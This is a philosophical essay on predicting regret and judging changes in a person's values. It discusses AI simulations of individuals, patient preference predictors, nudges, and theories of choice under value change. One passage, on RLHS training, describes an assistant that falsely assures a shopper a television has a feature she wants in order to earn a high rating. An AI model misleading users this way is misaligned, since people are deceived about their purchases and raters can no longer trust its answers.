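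Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Matching-LLM*, tested a similar kind of matching on survey questions. They paired American and Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey with people from the previous wave who had a similar age, sex, education, marital status, occupation and income. The earlier person's answer served as one prediction, and GPT-4o produced another from a description of the respondent. They then combined the two predictions and tested the combination on six questions they hadn't used to choose the weights. It came closer to the real average answer than GPT-4o alone in 11 of 12 comparisons, but for all six questions in China, the matched people's answers alone were closer than the combination. This is encouraging for forecasts based on similar people, although a method can get a group's average right while being wrong about most of its members.

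The characteristics that matter most for regret may also be missing from the database. Two women of the same age, income and education may differ in how much they care about living near their parents. Researchers would have to record this before the move, since the move may change it. They would also have to ask again afterwards, or their model could not distinguish a woman who regrets emigrating because family has become more important to her from one who regrets it because her employer went bankrupt. Phone studies can mostly ignore such changes, because a participant's values presumably stay the same over a few hours.

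Everyone in the database chose to go. If the woman is more reluctant than they were, their rate of regret may be too low for her. She might also regret staying, so she needs a second prediction, based on people who turned down similar offers.

### Simulating an individual

A forecaster could ask a language model to answer as the woman, instead of looking for people who resemble her. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) tested such simulations on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, different amounts of information about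 each person and had it predict answers they had withheld.

| Basis for the prediction | GSS answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's demographic details were hardly more accurate than assuming that they would give the most common answer. With the interview and survey answers, the simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that assumption and the consistency of the person's own answers. A forecaster who matches people only on age, sex and income should therefore expect to make many wrong predictions.

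Reports of such results can be misleading. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that simulations reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This is a ratio of two accuracies, not the share of answers the simulations got right. The equivalent ratio in the revised study is 72.8 divided by 79.5, or 92 per cent.

The extra information did not help with the economic games, in which people made choices such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic details, and 0.28 if the researchers predicted the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. A simulation can therefore reproduce a person's stated attitudes without predicting what they will do when money is at stake. Saying whether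 you regret a choice is more like answering a survey than playing a game, so simulations might predict regret better than these choices, but the study did not test this.

It also compared simulations with answers that people gave at about the time of the interview. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and information from which the model could infer it for about four in ten. An interview with the woman before she emigrates can't contain her verdict on ten years abroad. If the move changes her values, a simulation based on the interview may accurately reproduce her old values but not the ones by which she later judges the move. Researchers can easily ask a language model to imagine her ten years older, but to test whether it does so correctly, they would need interviews from before a decision and verdicts from long after it.

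Records of everyday behaviour might add what people leave out of interviews. For *Before You Say It* (2026), Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues had 14 people wear a smartwatch that recorded their conversations for seven to ten days. A language model extracted rules from the transcripts, for example that a person tends to deflect when someone in authority challenges them, but not when a peer does. It then used the rules to predict the person's next response in a conversation. A second language model graded the predictions from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.597 with the person's own rules, 0.463 with no history, and 0.460 with the rules of another, randomly chosen participant.

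Another person's rules were therefore no better than no rules, though rules from a carefully matched person might have been. Samaradivakara and colleagues hope that such a system could one day remind people of their goals just before they do something they will regret, such as buying on impulse. But their model predicted only what people would say, and participants picked the habits they wanted to change from those the model had already found.

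### Predicting what patients would want

Doctors sometimes need to know what an unconscious patient would choose. Most people leave no written instructions, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, so a relative usually has to decide. In many countries, the relative should choose what the patient would have chosen, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls substituted judgement.

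In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in imaginary situations. A model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preferences from those of similar people. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports the objection that a patient's treatment should depend on their own values, not on what people of the same age, race or class tend to want.

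The Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is a response to that objection. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes it as a language model that developers might build by further training on data about the individual patient, and compares it to a "digital psychological twin". Using personal data would partly meet the objection, but a prediction from a patient's old messages is still not a decision by the patient.

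Both proposals aim to recover the values that patients held when they could last decide for themselves. If illness has since changed those values, an accurate prediction of what a patient used to want may not match what the patient would want now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay stable, but about 30 per cent change unpredictably. It points out that a model might predict a person's present preferences about a future illness without predicting what that person will prefer once ill.

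Checking the predictions would be difficult too. Researchers can test a model on healthy people by withholding some of their answers from it, but this shows only how well it predicts healthy people's answers about imaginary illnesses. Many of the patients for whom the predictions matter most will never be able to say whether the treatment was right. Those who recover are a poor guide to the others, because recovering is a good reason to be glad of the treatment.

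### Simulating the outcome

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a 2025 method for training AI assistants, shows people a plausible simulation of what follows from an assistant's advice before they rate it. Developers often train assistants on ratings that people give as soon as they have read a reply. A shopper may give a high rating to an assistant that assures her a television has the feature she wants, and discover only at home that it doesn't. Seeing the simulation first makes a rating depend more on the advice's likely results and less on how good it sounded.

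A regret predictor could use this idea. Before deciding, the woman could read detailed accounts of an ordinary month in her tenth year abroad and an ordinary month in her tenth year at home, then say which choice she would regret. This might help if she would otherwise picture the new city and forget about the dark winters. But her answer would only be as reliable as the accounts, and a language model could easily make either life sound better than it would be.

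Even if the accounts were accurate, she would judge them by her present values. This hardly matters for the shopper, who will want the same things from a television when it arrives. But the woman may read at 30 that she sees her parents once a year and find this acceptable, then find it unbearable at 40. Her answer at 30 would be a better-informed judgement made in advance, but regret depends on the values she has later. To predict her regret, the simulation would have to include how her values change as well as how her life does, and nobody could check the predicted change in values against her own verdict until she had lived through it.

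## When a person's later approval shows that a change was good

Philosophers disagree about when later approval is good evidence that a choice or a change was right. If a forecaster correctly told the woman with the job offer that at 40 she would be glad to have moved abroad, it would seem to follow that she should go. But the forecaster could just as correctly tell Bob that he will be glad to have seen the conspiracy material, and that is no reason to show it to him.

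### Being glad of a bad choice

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that expecting to be glad you did something doesn't always show that you should do it. The inference is reasonable when she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, and concludes that she should work because tomorrow she will be glad she did. But a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way. She knows that she would find motherhood easier when she is older, and that a baby now would make it much harder to get a good education. She also knows that she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited. It would be a mistake for her to conceive now, even though she would be glad she did.

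Relying on later gladness may be a mistake even when the gladness is reasonable. At 30, the young mother may admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still not wish that she had, because then her son wouldn't exist. She needn't be confused or misinformed, and Harman thinks her preference is entirely reasonable. In other cases the gladness is unreasonable. Harman imagines a drug that leads people to make terrible choices and feel happy with them, and an expedition on which misleading evidence convinces the explorer that she has made an important discovery. Anyone who knew about the drug or the evidence in advance would discount the gladness.

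Her later preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child. At fourteen she doesn't love him, because he doesn't exist yet, so she lacks what will later justify the preference. She can therefore correctly predict that she will have a reasonable preference and still have no reason to act on it now.

Harman's other main example is more controversial. The parents of a deaf baby can choose a cochlear implant, a surgical device that would let him hear fairly well. If they decline, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose character and friendships owe a lot to his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone very different. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because deafness limits a life more than it adds to it. Some deaf advocates reject that comparison, but her argument against relying on later gladness depends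 only on the weaker claim that parents are not required to prefer leaving their baby deaf.

In both examples, the person will be glad whatever they choose. If the girl waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad that she waited, so her future gladness would support both conceiving now and waiting. Harman argues that this does not fully explain what went wrong. If it were the only problem, gladness on both sides would at least show that both choices were reasonable, and conceiving at fourteen is not. Comparing how glad the person would be after each choice does not help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children, a career she enjoys and barely enough money. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet Mary would be passionately glad to have had the child and only mildly glad to have decided against it.

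Working on the paper is different because Harman will be glad she did it for the same reason she ought to do it, which is that it is the better way to spend the evening. She thinks gladness usually works like this, so it is normally good evidence about what to do. It is not good evidence if it will be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

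The inability to identify with one's alternative self is the most important of these for value change. Harman considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She now doesn't mind what others call her laziness, and she likes her habit of challenging authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and make her value those traits. She would be glad she had joined, but she doesn't think this gives her a reason to join.

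A forecaster advising the woman with the job offer therefore needs to predict why she will be glad. Her gladness is a reason to go if it comes from the work turning out to be as interesting as she hoped at 30. It is a much weaker reason if she is glad because by then she can't imagine being the sort of person who stays near her parents.

### Trusting a later self's beliefs

The inference from later gladness seems so natural partly because a similar inference about beliefs is often sound. If Ruth somehow knew that tomorrow's forecast would leave her 80 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, she might as well be 80 per cent confident today. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into a general requirement in 1984, which he called *Reflection*:

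P(A, given that my later confidence in A will be r) = r

Here P is a person's present confidence. In effect, people should treat their later selves as experts.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with an argument about betting. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses this argument and a case that David Christensen devised against the principle. In that case, an imaginary drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman knows she will take LSQ tonight, and now thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that she can fly. Today she is willing to sell, for one cent, a ticket that obliges her to pay a dollar if she can fly. Tomorrow she will be willing to buy, for 99 cents, a ticket that entitles her to a dollar if she can fly. The two tickets cancel out, so she loses 98 cents whether or not she can fly.

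She could avoid this loss by becoming 99 per cent confident now, as Reflection requires, but that would be absurd. Briggs argues that a sure loss of this kind doesn't always show that a person's beliefs are inconsistent. Here it shows only that she rightly doubts her own future judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew beforehand that the sirens' song would disorder his mind.

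Briggs therefore restricts the principle. People should defer to their later selves completely only if they are certain that those selves will have learned nothing false, and will have revised their beliefs in the way that they now think correct. Almost nobody can be certain of that, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else:

P(A, given that my later confidence in A will be r) = r − D

D is the amount by which a person expects their later confidence to exceed what their evidence will support. Suppose a magician called Persi is about to say how a fair coin landed. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will be certain he is right either way. If he says heads, the chance that he is right is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. So if you learn today that you will be certain of heads tomorrow, you should be 95 per cent confident of heads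 now, and D is 0.05. With LSQ, D is 0.989, which is nearly all of the woman's later confidence, so she can ignore what she will believe.

Another of Briggs's examples is closer to a change of values, because it involves a change in the standards someone judges by. An agnostic is considering a PhD at an imaginary university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. She expects to leave 90 per cent confident that God exists. How much this prediction should affect her confidence now depends on how the course would change her mind. If it would teach her to notice real evidence that she now overlooks, she should already move towards 90 per cent. If it would only ruin her standards, she should ignore the prediction. If it would do a little of both, she should move part of the way.

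This also applies to values, up to a point. Ruth has more reason to trust her future concern for animals if it comes from visiting farms and reading about what pigs can feel than if it comes from a flatmate's nagging.

But Harman argues that a principle like Reflection fails for preferences even when the later self's judgement is perfectly good. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about whether a coin landed heads doesn't change overnight. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love and who they have become, and these do change. The young mother at 30 is at least as good a judge as she was at fourteen, but the fourteen-year-old still shouldn't adopt her older self's preference.

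Harman finds the same mistake in an argument about one of Derek Parfit's cases. A patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, anyone would choose Sunday. But a patient who wakes on Sunday morning unable to remember whether he has had an operation will hope that he had the more painful one the day before, because then it would be over. Some philosophers call this hope irrational, since he has learned nothing that makes the greater pain better. Harman replies that a preference can be reasonable on Sunday without having been reasonable on Thursday.

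### Asking a judge whom the change has altered

Regret is least informative about a change when the change also affects how the person judges it. The best-known cases are adaptive preferences, which Jon Elster analysed in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Similarly, a clerk who stops wanting promotion after his firm repeatedly passes him over may have decided that promotion isn't worth having because he couldn't get it.

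Elster held that people adjust in this way without being aware of it, and that doing so relieves their frustration. It differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning that the thing wasn't worth having. One way to distinguish it from learning is to see how the person responds when the option returns. If the firm offers the clerk promotion and he eagerly accepts, he had probably only been protecting himself from disappointment. If he declines because he has seen how managers spend their days, he has probably learned that the job isn't worth having.

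This test works only while the old desire can still be revived. After thirty years, the clerk might decline out of habit, or because he has built his idea of himself around not being a manager. Bob is even harder to test because his preference didn't adapt to a lack of options. The conspiracy material was always available, and he will go on choosing it.

People can also approve of a limitation without deceiving themselves. Harman mentions Elizabeth Barnes's criticism of the view that deaf people prefer their own lives only because they have adapted to deafness. Harman doesn't think the preference is misguided in any way, but she denies that it shows deafness is as good as hearing, because people can reasonably prefer the traits that made them who they are even if they would have been better off without them.

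### The "as judged by themselves" test

Governments face the same problem when they influence people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) recommends nudges, which gently steer people while leaving every option open. One example is listing the healthier dishes first on a cafeteria menu. Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", to keep officials from imposing their own idea of a good life.

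Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines asking people after a nudge whether they are glad of it, once they have all the relevant evidence, plenty of time to think and no biases. The test is hypothetical because nobody can put people in that position. Pettigrew adds that the question has to be about the nudge as well as the choice. For example, a man may be glad that he ate the salad but resent the official who steered him to it.

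Sugden (2016) objected that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves". The first applies to many nudges but does not rule out paternalism. The second does rule it out, but applies in far fewer cases than they have in mind.

In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) replied by distinguishing between cases. Some people already have clear preferences, and a nudge helps them get what they want, much as a signpost does. Others lack self-control, and a nudge can help them overcome that. But some people would be content with the result of either of two opposite nudges, and some have later preferences that the nudge itself produced. Sunstein accepts that in these last two cases the test doesn't identify a single right answer.

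One of his examples is Thomas, who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. Sugden (2017) stood by his criticism and thought it was wrong to describe such a nudge as changing Thomas's preferences. A doctor who talks mainly about the benefits may only have drawn Thomas's attention to them. If so, Thomas might answer differently after an equally long conversation about the risks, and his approval would be poor evidence of what he values.

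In other cases, a nudge does change a person's values. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem in 2019, and Pettigrew illustrates it with a reluctant parent. The government nudges someone who would rather stay childless into adopting, and once they love the child, they are glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though the government changed what they want by steering them towards a life they didn't want. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) call the test indeterminate for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think a direct measure of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared.

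An obvious repair is to require that people endorse a nudge both before and after it. The reluctant parent's nudge would then fail the test. Pettigrew thinks the repaired test still goes wrong, and contrasts the reluctant parent with an eager one. His numbers show how much the person values each life at the time.

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reluctant parent, before adopting** | 12 | 8 |
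| **Reluctant parent, after adopting** | 4 | 128 |
| **Eager parent, before adopting** | 120 | 128 |
| **Eager parent, after adopting** | 8 | 12 |

The eager parent slightly prefers parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, so they would approve of a nudge towards adoption at both times. But becoming a parent also makes them value life in general far less. Pettigrew concludes that it would be better for them to stay childless, with a slight regret and a life worth 120, than to become a parent and have a life worth 12.

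The case may also be a counterexample to a principle that Harman left open. She suggested that later attitudes might settle whether to act if someone will be glad to have acted and would regret not acting, as long as both attitudes are reasonable and the person's judgement hasn't got worse. The eager parent seems to meet these conditions but, if Pettigrew is right, should not adopt. A defender of the principle could say that a person who has come to value everything so little is no longer a good judge. They could also refuse to compare the 120 with the 12, since two different selves gave these scores and there may be no common scale. The only remaining consideration would then be that both selves think parenthood is better.

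Pettigrew replies to Paul and Sunstein that people should still be asked at both times, but should answer by a weighted average of the values of all their selves instead of by their values at the moment. The eager parent's nudge then fails. But with the weights he uses as an illustration, the reluctant parent's nudge passes because the later self values parenthood so highly, and this was the nudge that had made the original test look wrong. Pettigrew accepts that governments may sometimes nudge people into choices that will change their values, but only if officials know how much weight each person gives to their future selves or, if the person has never thought about it, have strong evidence of what they would decide.

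### Rival tests on one case

Other philosophers look for a better test than approval alone. Their tests are easiest to compare on a single example. The young lawyer who joined a corporate firm for the money came to care about status and disliked this in herself. Suppose instead that the lawyer, Clara, is pleased with how she has changed.

At 25, Clara planned to leave her law firm after three years and work for poor clients. At 35 she is still there, loves winning and being known for it, and thinks her old plan was naive. Nobody lied to her or threatened her. But the firm pays for dinner only when staff eat in the office after eight, so for ten years she has eaten mostly with colleagues and has lost touch with her other friends. A partner introduced the dinners because he had noticed that lawyers with few friends outside the firm tended to stay. Clara doesn't know this. She is now glad of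 the change in her, though it would have appalled her at 25.

**Higher-order desires.** Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. Frankfurt's test is whether people want to be moved by the desires that move them. Clara's ambition passes this test, unlike the addict's craving, because she wants to win and is happy to be someone who wants to win.

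Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If Clara's wish to win needs a second wish to approve it, the second would seem to need a third. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly and has no urge to question it further. This explains why Clara doesn't need endless approvals, but it doesn't help with the worry about her dinners. At 25 she wanted not to become like this, and her higher-order desires have since changed along with her ambition.

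Frankfurt accepted that consequence. He thought that how people came to have their desires makes no difference to whether the desires are their own. He may be right about that, but his view gives an odd result when used to test whether a change was legitimate. A manipulated change fails the test if the victim is still in conflict about it, but passes if the manipulator has removed the conflict too.

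**Acceptance of the value's history.** John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) argues that a desire is a person's own only if they didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to that process. They must also be able to reflect on it clearly, without self-deception. This is close to reflective endorsement. To apply this test to Clara, somebody has to tell her about the partner and the dinners. She might be furious and begin to see her ambition as something the firm did to her, or she might laugh and say she would have outgrown the old plan anyway.

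If Clara laughs, a critic will say that the firm shaped the person who is laughing. Pettigrew makes a similar point about the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's view that people are autonomous if, on reflection, they endorse both their ends and the way those ends were formed. Someone whom the government has nudged into parenthood could easily endorse both. Christman can reply that the reflection doesn't count if the process itself damaged the person's ability to reflect, and ten years of talking mostly to colleagues may have damaged Clara's. That is a fair answer, but it depends on knowing which influences do such damage, and we can't learn that from Clara's acceptance.

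Pettigrew instead finds the wrong in who shapes the person's ends. Families, friends and newspapers help shape everyone's ends, but he is troubled that the nudged parent's ends are shaped partly by a government, which has great power over the parent's life. Clara's firm arguably has similar power over her, since it controls her salary, hours and prospects. On this view, the partner may have wronged her even if she accepts everything he did.

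In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who work to acquire a value that they don't yet fully grasp. A student may take a class in classical music because she suspects the music has something in it that she can't yet hear. She can't fully explain why it is worth the effort, but she expects to understand better as she learns. If she comes to love the music, her approval is some evidence that the change was good, because she had been trying to see the value she now sees in it. Ruth, who wanted to care about animals before she did, is in the same position.

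Clara did not aspire to love winning. She wanted three years' salary and came to love winning without meaning to. Her approval therefore doesn't complete anything she had set out to do, though this alone doesn't make the change a bad one. People often change for the better without trying to. For example, a man may lose a prejudice he never aspired to lose because the person at the next desk happens to belong to the group he disliked. Callard's account is more convincing as a description of one good way to change than as a condition that every good change must meet.

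Aspirants can also be wrong. A novice might struggle for years towards a contentment that the monastery can't give him. He has many chances to notice that it isn't working, though, whereas someone who makes a single leap has none. Callard argues that becoming a parent is also usually a long process of learning to value something, and less like a leap than Paul suggests. But a novice who has given up his career and flat may find it hard to admit a mistake, so his eventual approval needs some checking too.

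**An idealised self.** Ideal adviser theories replace the actual person's approval with that of an improved version of them. Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s that what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Clara's idealised self would know about the dinners and what it is like to win a large case or keep a family from being evicted.

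David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected in the 1990s that no single adviser may be able to know all this, because living some lives stops people from appreciating others. An adviser who had spent ten years defending tenants might find corporate law trivial. One possible remedy is for the adviser to forget each life before sampling the next, and compare them all at the end. She would still have to compare them by some set of values, and Clara's values at 25 may give a different answer from her values at 35.

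Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which Armstrong criticised with his story about destroying all life, applies a similar idea to humanity. The idealised people would have learned more and also grown further together. Growing can change their values, so the route they take matters even more than it does for an adviser who only learns facts.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that they may lead to different values. Clara could start learning more with a month in a free legal clinic or with a month of conversations with the firm's happiest partners, and her present attitudes may not favour either. In Kovařík's landscape, she may be able to reach several stable points, and calling them all "what Clara would want on reflection" gives no way to choose between them.

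Yudkowsky's proposal includes a partial answer, which is to act where the extrapolations agree and hold back where they don't. Both of the better-informed Claras would probably want somebody to tell Clara why the firm pays for dinner, even if they disagreed about whether she should resign. How much this helps depends on how often the idealised selves agree, which nobody knows. Carlsmith still sees a use for idealisation, because it can show people things about their values that they had missed. But at some point they may have to decide what to care about instead of waiting to discover what an ideal self would say.

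In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. Preferences leave out much of what people mean when they call an action loyal or cruel, and some values may be incommensurable, meaning there is no common measure by which to rank them. Informing the preferences doesn't solve either problem. Clara could know everything about both careers and still be unable to say whether excellence matters more than service. If she did rank them, the ranking alone wouldn't show whether she was moved by love of the work or by fear of seeming a failure. Information also can't determine which preferences to inform, those she had at 25 or those she has now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would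 negotiate and agree on.

In her 2023 essays on what she calls the value change problem, Nora Ammann starts from the observation that values are malleable and that some changes in them are legitimate while others are not. Someone who wants to respect another person's values can therefore go wrong either by manipulating that person or by treating their current values as fixed. Ammann judges a change by the process that produced it, especially by how far the person could direct it.

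Clara could have left the firm at any time, so she had some control. But a person who is drifting needs ways to notice it, and Clara lost one of hers as the dinners gradually separated her from people who remembered what she had planned. The change would look more legitimate if she had spent an evening a week at a legal advice centre throughout those years and had come to prefer corporate work anyway. This concern doesn't depend on what she says at 35, and a friend could have raised it when she was 27.

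It is hard to know where to draw the line, because every job, marriage and school narrows the company people keep, and nobody fully determines how their own values develop. Ammann's defenders can accept that self-determination comes in degrees and still treat some cases as clear. A law firm that arranges things so that its lawyers won't reconsider is different from one whose lawyers simply work late, even if both groups end up with the same values and are equally pleased with them.

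But a legitimate change need not be a good one. A man could keep all his old friends, read widely, consider every objection and still come to think that cruelty to animals doesn't matter. He would have directed the change himself, and he might endorse it on reflection for the rest of his life. Anyone who thinks he has changed for the worse has to argue that cruelty to animals is wrong, because they will find no fault in how he came to his view.

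## Decision rules for a person whose values will change

Someone who is sure that a change in their values would be legitimate still has to decide whether to go through with it. The best option may depend on whether they judge by their present values or their later ones. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices.

### Fading ideals and unimaginable experiences

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise not to consent if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should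 think of him as no longer existing.

Suppose at 50 he asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. He will answer that he is the same man and that it is his land. He should give the land away according to his values at 25, but keep it according to his values at 50.

It is pointless to order a dessert for Friday that you won't want on Friday. Ideals are different because, as Bykvist points out in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), people don't usually hold them only on condition that they will go on holding them. Someone can want to be honest in future even if by then they have become dishonest and no longer care. The young nobleman wants the peasants to have the land in the same way, so giving it away need not be pointless even though he will later want it.

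In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker treats prudence as judging a person's life as a whole. That requires a single account of what is good for the person, which is hard to find if they hold conflicting ideas of the good at different times.

Unlike the nobleman, who has a fair idea of what it is like to own land, the people in L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) can't know what they are choosing. On the orthodox theory of rational choice, a person should choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. They can't work out the expected utility because they won't know how good being a vampire is until they have become one. Vampires may recommend it, but their values changed when they became vampires.

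Paul argues that having a first child is a similar choice. People can't assign a utility to life as a parent beforehand. Even if they could, they wouldn't know whether to use its utility for them now or for the person they would become. She suggests that they instead ask whether they want to discover what that new life and new self would be like.

The main reply, which Pettigrew defends in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), is that people can treat ignorance of their own utilities like any other uncertainty. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would rate life as a parent at 10 and a 40 per cent chance that she would rate it at 3. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, and she can compare this with the utility of staying childless even though she doesn't know what parenthood is like. She could base the probabilities on what similar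 parents say. Parts of the experience will also be familiar, as Bykvist noted in a review of Paul's book. She may know what broken nights are like or have looked after a nephew.

Paul objects that people who choose this way aren't choosing authentically, because they rely on statistics about others instead of their own sense of what the life would be like. That may be a loss in a decision as personal as having a child. But a patient who chooses an operation because most patients are glad they had it is also relying on statistics about others, and few people would call that irrational. In practice, nobody can yet give the woman reliable probabilities, because predictions of what one individual will regret are still poor.

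The reply also deals only with her ignorance. If she rates parenthood at 2 now and knows for certain that she would rate it at 10 after having a child, she still has to decide which number to use.

### Present values or later ones

The simplest rule is to use one's present values, as the nobleman does when he signs. These are the values the person cares about when choosing. But one of Pettigrew's examples shows that the rule can give bad advice if applied carelessly. If Erik pays an extra £50 into his pension this month, he will get a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but will probably hate it then, so he should obviously keep his £50.

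A defender of the rule can say that Erik's present values include wanting to enjoy himself in old age, and that the trip is a waste of money by those values. That seems right. Pettigrew's deeper complaint is that people who always decided by their present values could never move away from them unless doing so served those values. A young man with narrow sympathies would have no reason to take a job that would broaden them.

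The opposite rule is to judge each moment of a life by the values the person holds at that moment. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once refused to learn to like it because he would then eat it. His reason is funny because the only taste that matters is the one he has when he eats the broccoli, and by then he would like it.

The rule is less convincing when more than a person's tastes would change. Aneri has been offered jobs as a police officer and as a conservation officer for her local council. She now values conformity a little more than self-direction, and the council job would suit her fairly well. Police work would frustrate her as she is, but the training would make her value conformity much more, and the work would then suit her slightly better than the council job suits her now. If she judges each life by the values she would have while living it, she should join the police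 and become a rather different person for a tiny gain. Pettigrew thinks the rule gives too little weight to her present values. If she would accept any change of values for a slightly better fit, it is hard to see what it would mean for her to value something.

Another of his characters, Chinara, wants above all to have written a novel. She doesn't care for writing itself, and novelists have told her that they stopped caring about having written a book once they had finished it. If she writes hers, she will never have what she wants at the time she wants it. Yet writing it would hardly be irrational, since people often work for years towards something they won't live to see.

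The rule is also hard to follow. People who try to judge by their later values will tend to imagine values too close to their present ones, because of projection bias.

### A single standard behind the changes

Present and later values couldn't conflict if people's values never really changed. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that we can explain much apparent change in taste without supposing that tastes change. This is plausible for someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays, because they want an enjoyable dessert on both days. It is harder to name anything Aneri would want throughout her career. The best candidate is living a life she approves of at the time. But if that is her only lasting value, she should again judge each moment by what she approves of then, and the police job comes out best for the same reason as before.

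Alternatively, there may be one correct utility function, and people's values may be their best estimates of it. On this view, a musician who gives up her band for particle physics has changed her mind about which life is better, and she can treat the change like any other change of belief.

Pettigrew illustrates the view with Effie, who is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She thinks the true value of a soldier's life is equally likely to be 9 or 1, and she is sure that the value of a civilian's life is 5. Her estimate for the army is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so she is indifferent. She expects that by 30 she will be 90 per cent confident of one of the two figures, but she can't say which. She will then rate the army at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The average of these is 5, so it makes no difference whether she uses her present values or averages over her possible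 later ones.

The two agree only because Effie doesn't know which way she will change. The nobleman does know, and Briggs's advice on predicted changes of belief applies well to him. He should already be less sure of his ideals if he expects to lose them by learning something important about farming, but not if he expects wealth to make him selfish.

Pettigrew nevertheless rejects the view because it requires too many facts about value. Most people accept that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratched finger. But the view also requires a fact about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and exactly how much better. Someone who believes in only a few moral facts could still say that the nobleman's ideals are right, but those facts probably wouldn't settle Aneri's choice.

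People who wish they had different values, as Ruth did, might let that wish decide. Giang values seriousness and sees no point in joking, but he would like to care a little more about frivolity. He could do so by spending time with his friend Gail, so he has good reason to see her. But such a wish can change along with the values, as Clara's did, and Giang would then have to choose between his present wish and his later one. Pettigrew also sees no reason why Giang should resolve the conflict between his values and his wish by becoming less serious rather than by giving up the wish.

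### Bykvist's rule

Bykvist studies choices that determine which preferences a person will have. In one of his cases, a philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life they choose. In another, a person who marries will adopt such high standards for marriage that they would rather be single, but if they stay single, they will have lower standards and would rather be married.

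He sets out how each possible self would rate each life. A positive number means that they favour the life, a negative number that they dislike it, and zero that they are indifferent. With the married life first, his numbers for a case of this kind are:

| | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| **Self who marries** | −2 | 0 |
| **Self who stays single** | 8 | 6 |

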